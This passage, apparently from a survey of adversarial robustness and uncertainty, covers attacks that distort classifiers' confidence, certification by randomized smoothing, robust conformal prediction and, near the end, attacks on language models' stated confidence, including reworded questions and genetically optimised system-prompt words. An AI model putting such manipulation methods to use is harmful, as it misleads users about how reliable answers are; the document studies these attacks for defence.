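The theorem assumes two classes, enough data to remove all epistemic uncertainty, and training that has reached an equilibrium where no change to the weights would improve robustness. It also treats β as fixed, although adversarial training works by reducing it. Label ambiguity also matters, because if an image always belongs to class A, the second term has no weight and nothing in the loss discourages full confidence. The researchers regard the theory as a guide, not a full account.

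The argument that higher entropy makes uncertainty robust is informal. With two classes, entropy peaks at the decision boundary, so a network whose answers are hard to flip is also hard to make completely unsure. An attacker who wants to make the network overconfident starts from a higher entropy and must reduce it more to get below a given threshold. But starting higher doesn't limit how far the entropy can fall, and an attacker can reverse the ranking of two answers without making the network very confident in either.

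### Attacks on 23 robust networks

The researchers tested 15 CIFAR-10 networks and eight ImageNet networks from RobustBench, using 8,000 test images from each dataset. For every image, they ran 150 steps of PGD towards the class the network already predicted, and another 150 towards equal probabilities for all classes. The max-norm budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They call the gap between the two resulting entropies the uncertainty span.

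The average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet. With natural logarithms, the highest possible entropies are 2.30 and 6.91, so an attacker could typically move the entropy across 15% to 40% of its range. These figures exclude one CIFAR-10 network with a span of 0.15, which the researchers consider unreliable because the network's design obscures the gradient.

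The study didn't test any ordinary networks, so it can't show how much adversarial training narrows the span. As a rough comparison, Obadinma and colleagues' calibration attacks did far more damage to an ordinary network's calibration than to a RobustBench network's.

A narrow span alone also doesn't make uncertainty useful. A network that always gives every class the same probability has a span of zero, but its uncertainty is the same whether its answer is right or wrong. One small ResNet-18 had the narrowest span among the reliable CIFAR-10 results, but its accuracy under attack was only 52.5% and its entropy on unaltered images was among the highest.

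In a more practical test, the researchers mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures from ten CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had never seen. The attacker altered only the unfamiliar pictures, to make them look familiar. For five of six networks, the AUC for detecting the unfamiliar pictures fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, which had the widest span of all the CIFAR-10 networks, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which is worse than guessing.

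### Better calibrated or merely underconfident?

ECE does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, so the researchers used a signed version. It is roughly accuracy minus average confidence, so a positive value means the network is underconfident. The table gives some of the results. The overconfidence attack leaves the predicted class unchanged.

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Signed error, unaltered images | Signed error, overconfidence attack |
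|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust network | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, small ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 from 2019 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| ImageNet, most robust network | 78.9% | 59.6% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 from 2019 | 62.6% | 29.2% | 0.06 | −0.20 |
| ImageNet, fast training by Wong and colleagues | 55.6% | 26.2% | −0.01 | −0.28 |

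On unaltered images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and seven of the eight ImageNet networks were underconfident. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 93% of the images correctly but was poorly calibrated, with an average confidence of about 0.66, which is lower than its accuracy under attack. Temperature scaling could raise its average confidence to match its accuracy on unaltered images, but it would also make the network more confident about attacked ones.

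The overconfidence attack brought average confidence closer to accuracy in 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks. Their calibration errors after the attack were therefore small largely because they had been underconfident before it. In four ImageNet networks, confidence had less room to rise before exceeding accuracy, and the attack left them overconfident by 0.12 to 0.28.

Earlier researchers had seen lower confidence as an advantage. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design and found the robust ones less overconfident on both unaltered and attacked images. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that networks tend to be badly calibrated on inputs that are easy to attack. They softened the training labels most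 for those inputs, to discourage high confidence where it was least justified. Lowering confidence on all inputs helps only if a network was overconfident, and many recent ordinary networks are not.

### One robust network, read closely

Average confidence doesn't show whether a network is less certain when it is wrong. To measure this, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt trained networks with several adversarial methods under the same conditions (*Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, 2026). The table shows the results of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one.

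| Measure | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.1% | 54.4% | 51.6% |
| AUC for detecting errors | 0.868 | 0.777 | 0.975 |
| Average selective risk | 3.4% | 23.6% | 15.4% |
| Average selective risk with random ranking | 14.9% | 45.6% | 48.4% |

The network misclassifies about 15% of unaltered images, and when a wrong answer is paired with a right one, the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 87% of pairs. Under PGD, the network misclassifies 46% of images, and the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 78% of pairs. Compared with rejecting inputs at random, rejecting the most uncertain ones lowers the average selective risk by 77% on unaltered images but by only 48% under PGD. The PGD attack was designed only to cause errors, so an attacker who also tried to keep the network's uncertainty low on those errors could do more damage.

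AutoAttack causes more errors than PGD, yet these errors can be detected almost perfectly from the network's uncertainty. This is probably because AutoAttack's standard software returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the network. The right answers then keep the confidence they had without an attack, while the wrong ones come from altered images. A high AUC under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that uncertainty stays reliable under attack.

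A more robust network doesn't necessarily give better uncertainty estimates. IKL-AT, a 2024 method that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, raised accuracy under PGD to 59.4%. Its accuracy on clean images was almost the same as with standard adversarial training, but its AUC on those images was only 0.814, and its AUC under PGD didn't change. Sournac and colleagues found similar mismatches with other methods and kinds of data augmentation.

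### Teaching a network to doubt altered images

Standard adversarial training asks for full confidence in the correct class even when the attacker has used the whole budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead lowered the target confidence as the perturbation δ grows. For an attacked image with correct class y, the target probability of class k is

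λ · [1 if k = y, otherwise 0] + (1 − λ)/K, where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ.

The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the network's output, plus the ordinary cross-entropy on unaltered images. With ten classes and ρ = 10, the target for the correct class is 1 on an unaltered image, 0.41 when the perturbation is a tenth of its maximum allowed size, and 0.10 when it is half. The training attack uses PGD to find confident errors by raising the probability of the most likely wrong class.

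At test time, the system rejects predictions with low confidence. Stutz and colleagues trained only on max-norm perturbations, but found that rejection also protected against larger perturbations and attacks measured in other norms. The method was also more accurate on unaltered images than standard adversarial training. They tested it with attacks designed to maximize confidence, which are a better test than attacks that ignore rejection.

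With this approach, an attacker needs only a small perturbation to make the system abstain, because the network has learned to give perturbed inputs low confidence. The approach therefore protects against confident errors but makes it easier to flood human reviewers with cases.

### Keeping the evidence stable

Sournac and colleagues' method, evidential adversarial training, is meant to keep both the answer and the uncertainty the same under attack. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each class. Let α_k = e_k + 1, and let S be the sum of the α_k. The probability of class k is α_k/S. The α_k also define a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities, and this distribution gets narrower as S grows. With two classes, evidence of (8, 0) and (80, 8) gives the same probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, but S is 10 in the first case and 90 in the second, so the second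 distribution is narrower.

The training loss is

L_clean(x, y) + β · D(log α(x), log α(x')).

The first term rewards evidence for the correct class and penalizes evidence for the others. D is a variant of the KL divergence that measures how much the evidence changes between the original image x and the attacked image x'. PGD chooses x' to maximize D within the budget. If no log α_k changes by more than 0.1, no class probability can change by more than about 22%. Training discourages the changes that PGD finds but doesn't guarantee such a limit.

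| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, PGD | AUC, unaltered | AUC, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 54.4% | 0.868 | 0.777 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 59.4% | 0.814 | 0.777 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2% | 58.7% | 0.857 | 0.791 |

The evidential network keeps most of IKL-AT's robustness and ranks its ordinary errors much better. Its advantage under attack is small and depends on how one measures uncertainty. Sournac and colleagues' main measure is the share of all inputs that a system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. When they used predictive entropy as the uncertainty score for every method, the evidential networks scored 13.1% and 13.2% under PGD with two kinds of data augmentation, compared with 13.4% and 13.3% for the best rival.

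The benefit doesn't seem to come from attacking the evidence during training. When the researchers replaced that attack with an ordinary one on the cross-entropy, the share of accepted errors, averaged over unaltered images and AutoAttack, fell from 6.7% to 6.4%. It rose to 8.2% without adversarial weight perturbation, an existing technique that also perturbs the network's weights during training. Results on other data were mixed. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, IKL-AT was more accurate under AutoAttack (30.8% against 27.8%) and did better on the accepted-error measure. The benchmark tested only attacks that aimed to cause errors, so it is unclear how well the evidential network would withstand an attack on its confidence.

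### An attacker who behaves at random

Standard adversarial training prepares a network for one worst-case perturbation of each input. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) instead describes the attacker as a random channel, a probability distribution p(x' | x, θ) over the altered inputs x' that could result from x when the network has weights θ. A Bayesian neural network then learns a distribution q over its weights by minimizing

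average over θ and x' of [−Σ log p(y | x', θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior),

where the sum runs over the training examples. If the channel always produces the worst perturbation and the network has a single set of weights, this reduces to standard adversarial training, apart from any penalty that comes from the prior.

In a version called MIX, the channel adds only random noise 40% of the time. Otherwise it takes one gradient step to raise the cross-entropy, the lead of a wrong class or the predictive entropy, and then adds noise. The table gives results on MNIST with a Euclidean budget of 2 (lower NLL is better).

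| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, 50-step PGD | Accuracy, entropy attack | NLL, unaltered | NLL, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 6% | 89% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| One-step adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 79% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| One-step attacks with added noise | 96% | 67% | 93% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| MIX | 97% | 70% | 94% | 0.22 | 2.88 |

MIX did much better than the undefended network, but its probabilities under PGD were still poor. Its NLL was 2.88, worse than the 2.30 it would have got by giving every digit a probability of 0.1. Since MIX classified 70% of the digits correctly, it must have assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

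The comparison with adversarial training is also less favourable to the framework than it looks, because the baseline was trained only on one-step attacks. Adding noise to those attacks raised accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%. The noise may help for the same reason that Wong and colleagues' random start does. If so, much of the gain would not require a Bayesian account of the attacker. A model trained on multi-step PGD would be a fairer baseline.

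The framework did well on regression, where standard methods offer less protection. On a wine-quality dataset, PGD raised the undefended network's NLL from 1.16 to 149. It raised the NLL only from 1.22 to 1.34 for a version of the framework whose channel was a second neural network trained to generate attacks.

The framework can also work at prediction time. Given a suspicious input, the system identifies the clean training examples that the attacker could have turned into it and averages the predictions for those examples. Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 spam filter was based on much the same reasoning. On MNIST, the better of two such defences kept 81% accuracy under PGD, but its NLL was 3.46 even on unaltered digits, and each prediction took about 2.5 seconds instead of 1.6 milliseconds.

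To test selective prediction, the researchers mixed digits with pictures of clothing and had the system discard the half of the inputs with the highest entropy. The attacker tried to make the network wrong and unsure about digits, and confident about clothing. MIX and the version with a learned attacker had the highest accuracy on the remaining inputs at every attack strength. The researchers' version of PGD+ raised entropy after causing an error, whereas Feng and colleagues' original lowered it. The test therefore did not include the attack most likely to get a misclassified digit accepted.

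## Can confidence be guaranteed for every small perturbation?

A failed attack shows only that one search found no harmful perturbation, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a model's worst-case accuracy. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every perturbation within a stated size. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model provably gets right under all those perturbations, is therefore a lower limit.

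*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a certificate as sound if it never approves an input whose prediction an attacker could change. A sound certificate may still reject safe inputs. The Lipschitz bound that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet was sound but far too loose to be useful. Exact solvers do much better on small networks, such as those Wong and colleagues checked on MNIST, but they don't scale to large ones.

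### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network itself. They turned it into a second classifier that averages over random noise, and certified that one. In the version that averages probabilities, smoothing works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input x. Add to every value in every copy an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
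2. Run the network on each noisy copy.
3. Average the probabilities for each class. The class with the highest average is the smoothed prediction, and its average is the smoothed confidence.

Suppose an attacker moves x a Euclidean distance R to x'. The noisy copies now come from a cloud centred on x'. If R is small compared with σ, this cloud overlaps heavily with the original one, so the average can't change much, however erratic the network is.

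To find the exact limit, imagine the worst possible network. Its output is between 0 and 1, its average around x is p, and its average around x' is as low as possible. Such a network outputs 1 at the points that become rarest when the cloud moves, and 0 everywhere else. With normal noise, a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move separates the two regions. The boundary is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Moving R towards the boundary gives

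smoothed confidence at x' ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ).

The same reasoning gives an upper limit of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ). These formulas depend on the network only through p, so they apply to a network of any size or design.

### A guaranteed range for the confidence

Cohen and colleagues counted how many noisy copies the network assigned to each label instead of averaging its probabilities, so a copy classified with 51% confidence counted as much as one classified with 99%. A label could therefore be certified even if the network had low confidence in it on almost every copy. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, averaged the probabilities and certified the confidence itself.

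If the smoothed confidence is 0.9, the noise has σ = 0.5 and the radius R is 0.25, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.282 and R/σ is 0.5. The lower limit is Φ(1.282 − 0.5), or about 0.78, and the upper limit is Φ(1.282 + 0.5), or about 0.96. The table gives the limits for other noise levels.

| Noise σ | Lowest confidence at radius 0.25 | Highest confidence at radius 0.25 | Radius at which confidence could reach 0.5 |
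|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.28 |

A class with a probability above 0.5 is always the predicted class, so the last column also gives a radius within which the label can't change. More noise gives a stronger guarantee for the same p, but it makes the images harder to classify, which tends to lower p.

The guarantee also applies in reverse, from an altered image to the original. If the system receives an image that may have been altered by up to 0.25, and the smoothed confidence is 0.9, the original would have received the same label with a confidence between 0.78 and 0.96. The label may still be wrong. If the network confidently misclassifies the original, changes within the guaranteed range won't correct the error.

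Nobody knows p exactly, because it is an average over infinitely many noisy copies. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and subtracted a margin for sampling error, so that the bound holds with 99.9% probability. For the simple bound above, the margin with m copies is √(ln(1000)/(2m)). With 100,000 copies the margin is 0.006, which lowers the guaranteed confidence in the example from 0.78 to 0.77. With 100 copies it is 0.19, which lowers the guarantee to 0.53.

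Kumar and colleagues also derived a tighter bound that uses the whole distribution of the scores. Suppose half of the noisy copies give the class a probability of 0.8 and the other half give it 1. The average is again 0.9, but the score is at least 0.8 on practically every copy, and moving the cloud of copies doesn't change that. The perturbation can reduce only the remaining 0.2, so the bound becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × Φ(0 − 0.5), or 0.86 instead of 0.78. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this bound certified clearly more images at a given confidence.

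### From single predictions to calibration

Kumar and colleagues note that their method gives no guarantee about calibration. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, and many small changes in confidence can add up to a large calibration error. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with a smoothed confidence of 0.8, and 80 of them are right, so its calibration error is zero. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.25, each confidence can move only between 0.63 and 0.91. If an attacker raises all of them to 0.91, the calibration error is 0.11. If the attacker lowers the confidence of the 80 right answers to 0.63 and raises that of the 20 wrong ones to 0.91, the error is 0.8 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.91, or about 0.48.

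Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, set out to bound this worst case. They considered only predictions whose labels smoothing had already certified, so the attacker can change confidences but can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Their version of the Brier score uses only the confidence in the predicted class. It is at its worst when every right answer has its lowest possible confidence l_n and every wrong answer its highest possible confidence u_n:

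worst Brier score = (1/N) [Σ (1 − l_n)² over right answers + Σ u_n² over wrong answers].

In the example with 100 predictions, the Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.27.

The expected calibration error is harder to bound, because right and wrong answers in the same bin partly cancel. Suppose there are three equal bins and two predictions. The right prediction's confidence can't fall below 0.7, and the wrong one's can be anything from 0.55 to 0.8. Confidences of 0.7 and 0.8 give the worst Brier score, but both fall in the top bin, so the calibration error is only 0.25. Lowering the wrong prediction's confidence to just under 2/3 moves it to the middle bin, so the errors no longer cancel and the calibration error rises to 0.48.

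The attacker therefore has to choose a bin as well as a confidence for every prediction. Emde and colleagues wrote this as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solved it approximately with a method that improves the bins and the confidences in turn. The method took under two minutes for 7,000 predictions and 15 bins. But it may miss the true maximum and return a value below the real worst case, so only the Brier bound is a strict certificate.

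They also fine-tuned networks on images perturbed to worsen calibration. The table gives the worst-case results on CIFAR-10 for networks whose certified accuracy was within three percentage points of the best at each Euclidean radius. "Further training" means extra ordinary adversarial training.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Calibration error, adversarial training | Calibration error, further training | Calibration error, calibration training | Brier score, adversarial training | Brier score, calibration training |
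|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 0.088 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.427 | 0.422 | 0.289 | 0.209 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.517 | 0.471 | 0.363 | 0.249 |

At a radius of 0.5, almost all of the improvement in calibration error came from longer training. Calibration training made a clear difference of its own only at a radius of 1. On ImageNet, the worst-case error of the adversarially trained networks was 0.231 at a radius of 0.05, 0.637 at 0.5 and 0.683 at 2, and calibration training lowered these by less than 0.02. Knowing only that the calibration error can't exceed about 0.64 would be of very little use to a doctor.

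### Bin by bin in medical images

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, wanted a bound for existing networks that needs neither retraining nor noise. For each confidence bin, they limit the gap between accuracy and average confidence under attack by

gap on unaltered images + √(ln(2/0.05)/(2m)) + L · R,

where m is the number of images in the bin. The second term allows for sampling error and is 0.14 for 100 images. L is the largest gradient norm of the confidence among the bin's images, so L · R estimates how far an attacker can move the confidence. The method uses only images far enough from the edges of their bin to stay inside it under attack, according to the same estimate.

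They tested the method on 11 sets of medical images, including blood cells, skin lesions and retinas, with a Euclidean radius of 0.1. On the eight sets where the test images resembled those used to compute the bounds, the measured gap for vision transformers stayed within the bound in 90% to 99% of bins. For two simpler methods, which use the gap measured under noise or under a particular attack as the bound, the share was less than half that. But the bounds were loose, differing from the measured gap by an average of 0.32 to 0.50 for the two smaller transformers. On the three sets where the test images differed, the measured gap for a ResNet-18 under PGD stayed within the bound in only 23% of bins.

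This isn't a certificate in the sense of a guarantee for every perturbation. The gradient at an image gives the slope there, but the confidence may change faster nearby. If a network masks its gradient, the formula even implies that the confidence can't change at all. The sampling term also has to cover any change in accuracy, but an attacker who flips labels can lower accuracy by far more than sampling error. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that the slope is an approximation and that they don't guarantee accuracy, and they call the work an exploratory first step.

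### Sets of labels instead of a single confidence

Conformal prediction replaces the confidence with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. The usual procedure needs some labelled images that the network hasn't trained on:

1. Give each of these calibration images a score of 1 minus the probability of its correct class. A high score means a bad prediction.
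2. Sort the scores. With 99 images and a target of 90%, take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new image, return every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new image could equally well have been any of the calibration images. The score of its correct class is therefore equally likely to be in any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% probability of being in the first 90.

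An attacker breaks this assumption by altering only the new image. Suppose the attacker lowers the correct class's probability from 0.5 to 0.2. The class's score then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the class drops out of the set. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022), an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier reduced coverage, the share of sets that contain the right label, from 90% to about 30%.

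Gendler and colleagues restored the coverage guarantee by smoothing the scores. They average each score over noisy copies of the input and apply Φ⁻¹ to the average. An attacker within radius R can raise the result by at most R/σ, so adding R/σ to the threshold offsets the attack. With σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, a threshold of 0.7 on the averaged score becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.7) + 0.5), or 0.85. The set now contains every class with a smoothed probability of at least 0.15 instead of 0.3, so it can hold up to six classes instead of three.

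In their CIFAR-10 example, this restored the coverage with only slightly larger sets. But Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) found in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the guarantee holds only for the exact average, while the method estimates that average from a limited number of copies without allowing for the error. When they allowed for this error, the sets often grew to include every label. They then reshaped the scores and changed the training so that raising the threshold would let in fewer extra labels. This made the sets up to 4.36 times smaller on CIFAR-10, 5.46 times on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 times on ImageNet. If the original sets contained every label, these reductions would leave, at best, about 2.3 labels out of 10, 18 out of 100 and 59 out of 1,000.

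A later paper, *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025), introduced a method that needs only one noisy copy per image. It applies the smoothing bound to the coverage rate instead of the scores. Coverage is a probability, so an attacker cannot lower it from p to below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ). With σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, aiming for 96.3% coverage on unaltered images guarantees 90% under attack. The prediction sets were about as large as those of *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) with 64 to 128 copies per image. For 5,000 ImageNet images and a large model, the computation took less than three minutes instead of nearly six hours.

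They also used the method to mark the parts of street photographs that might show a given object, while limiting the share of the object's pixels it missed. At a radius of 0.06, the guarantee increased the marked area from 8.3% to 11.0% of the image for cars, and from 18.9% to 25.2% for pedestrians. Pedestrians actually filled only 1.6% of the image.

With a single copy, the same image can get a small set on one run and a large one on the next. The guarantee also holds only on average over the noise, so an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it.

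### Compute, accuracy and radius

Smoothing takes a lot of computation. It accounted for about 3,200 of the roughly 5,000 GPU hours in Emde and colleagues' experiments. In their 2026 paper, Zargarbashi and colleagues try to avoid most of this computation with a proxy, a quick test on one noisy copy. They tune the proxy so that, over many inputs, it approves an input with a changed prediction at most 5% of the time. The table compares the proxy with ordinary smoothing on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14.

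| Method | Network runs per image | Share of images approved | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1% | For each image |
| Proxy alone | 51 | 56.1% | On average |
| Proxy, with smoothing for the images it rejects | 829 | 72.4% | On average |

Fifty of the runs in each case are used to choose the label. The average guarantee is weaker against an attacker who can choose which images to submit, because the proxy may make most of its mistakes on a few kinds of image.

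Certified accuracy also depends on the noise. Emde and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained with different amounts of noise and different attacks. The table shows four of them.

| Noise σ | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.20 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 84.3% | 76.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 73.4% | 68.6% | 57.6% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 52.6% | 50.2% | 44.9% | 37.2% |
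| 1.00 | 46.4% | 44.0% | 39.3% | 31.4% |

Accuracy at the smallest radius gives a rough idea of accuracy on unaltered images, where the best ordinary networks reach 99.5%. The zeros appear because sampling limits the radius that smoothing can certify. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the evidence supports a probability of only 0.99993, so the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ, or 0.46 for σ = 0.12 and 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

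### What a Euclidean guarantee says about a max-norm attack

If an attacker changes each of n input values by ε, the perturbation has a Euclidean norm of ε√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the usual max-norm budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean norm of up to 1.74. A certificate with a Euclidean radius of 0.25 covers every max-norm attack only up to 1.15/255, and a radius of 1 covers those up to 4.6/255. Both certificates also cover some attacks that the max-norm budget excludes, such as changing a single value by the whole radius.

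The mismatch is worse for larger images. An ImageNet photograph usually enters the network as 150,528 values. Changing every value by one step of an 8-bit image gives an L2 norm of 1.5, about ten times the radius of 0.14 in the comparison of smoothing and its proxy. A certificate with a radius of 0.14 would therefore not cover the change that made a network classify Goodfellow and colleagues' panda as a gibbon. Covering RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require a radius of about 6.1.

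Changing the type of noise may not help much, since Kumar and colleagues cite several studies of why smoothing works poorly for max-norm attacks on large images. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) instead uses software to bound a network's outputs directly, which can handle the max norm. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks that limit how fast their outputs can change. Both methods need only one run per image, but Zargarbashi and colleagues put their Euclidean radii at around 0.02, about a tenth of those possible with smoothing.

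## Does a language model's confidence survive small changes to its input?

Certificates for images cover every change within a measured distance. In text, one can count the edited words, but a single edit may preserve a question's meaning or reverse it. Researchers therefore test whether a language model's confidence stays the same when they reword a question without changing its meaning.

### What counts as a small change to a text?

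A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers, but a gradient-sign step almost always produces numbers that belong to no token. An attacker who can only submit text has to search, trying synonyms, typos or added words and keeping the ones that work. To lower the model's confidence, the attacker solves

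minimize confidence(X') subject to similarity(X, X') > τ,

where X is the original question, X' the altered one and τ a threshold. The similarity often comes from another network that compares the two sentences.

Checking whether an altered question keeps its meaning is much less reliable than measuring the size of a change with a norm. "Which drug is safe in pregnancy?" and "Which drug is unsafe in pregnancy?" differ by two letters but need different answers. An altered question can also keep its meaning but read unnaturally. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) therefore measures fluency separately, using the probability that a reference language model assigns to the question. Attacks that used a language model to rewrite the question produced more natural text and caused more errors.

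### Three kinds of confidence

A language model's token probabilities are the closest equivalent of a classifier's confidence. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers get low values. Researchers often correct for this by taking the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and its cube root is 0.71.

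Agreement among sampled answers can be measured without access to the model's probabilities. If a user asks the same question ten times and seven answers have the same meaning, the confidence is 0.7. Stated confidence is the number the model writes when asked for one, as in "I am 80% sure".

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Stated confidence is especially uninformative in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, under simple prompts, models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

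### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for edits that lower a model's stated confidence. Two of their attacks delete each word in turn to see how much the confidence changes, then edit the most influential words, one using synonyms and the other using both synonyms and typos. Two simpler attacks make random edits. The table shows results on medical questions, common misconceptions and questions that need several steps of reasoning, averaged over four ways of asking for the confidence. Drops are in percentage points.

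| Model | Edits | Average drop, all questions | Share of questions with a drop | Average drop on those | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Chosen synonyms | 5.8 | 29.3% | 18.5 | 22.2% |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Random word edits | 7.6 | 42.5% | 17.6 | 42.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | Random word edits | 4.7 | 32.5% | 13.2 | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | Random word edits | 4.8 | 37.9% | 11.1 | 13.3% |
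| GPT-4o | Chosen words, including typos | 6.6 | 46.7% | 11.9 | 25.0% |

The attacks changed many answers but lowered average confidence only slightly. The size of the drop depended heavily on how the prompt asked for confidence. On the reasoning questions, the synonym attack lowered GPT-3.5's confidence from 96.3% to 95.6% when the prompt asked for just an answer and a confidence score, but from 85.2% to 71.1% when it asked for a confidence score at every step.

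Some of these drops may not be failures. Random word edits include deletions, and a model should be less sure about a question that has lost an important word. One of the four ways of asking averages several randomly sampled responses, so the resulting confidence varies between runs. An attack that keeps the lowest of several confidence scores would report a drop even if its edits had no effect.

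Stated confidence also barely changed when it should have. Obadinma and Zhu removed words from each question one at a time, starting with the most important words. Average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even with most of the question gone, while the answers changed more and more often.

Another attack added words to the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every question. A genetic algorithm started from lists of words about uncertainty and repeatedly recombined the lists that lowered confidence most. On Llama-3-8B, the resulting words lowered average confidence by 10.3 points, compared with 0.3 for random words about uncertainty. On GPT-3.5, they lowered it by only 1.6 points. Rewording every prompt before the model saw it was a poor defence, because it also changed the stated confidence for 34% to 92% of harmless prompts. That percentage depended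 mostly on how the prompt asked for the confidence.

All these attacks tried to lower confidence. Raising it in wrong answers would be more dangerous, but confidence is usually near its maximum already, so there is little room to raise it. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), short remarks of approval before the question raised stated confidence the most, but criticism and irrelevant remarks raised it too. The remarks also weakened the link between stated confidence and the token probabilities. The models tested included the old Llama 2 family.

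### Stable, or merely insensitive?

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten confidence methods on 11 language models, including GPT-4o. They reworded only the instruction that accompanied each question, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". Their robustness score is one minus the standard deviation of the confidence across ten such prompts, averaged over questions. A score of 0.98 means that confidence typically varied by about 0.02.

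They also sampled ten answers to each question and compared the model's confidence in them. Their sensitivity score measures how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The table gives averages over all the models on science questions (SciQ) and questions about less well-known facts (PopQA).

| Method | Robustness, SciQ | Sensitivity, SciQ | Robustness, PopQA | Sensitivity, PopQA |
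|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is true | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Classifier on internal activity after the question | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
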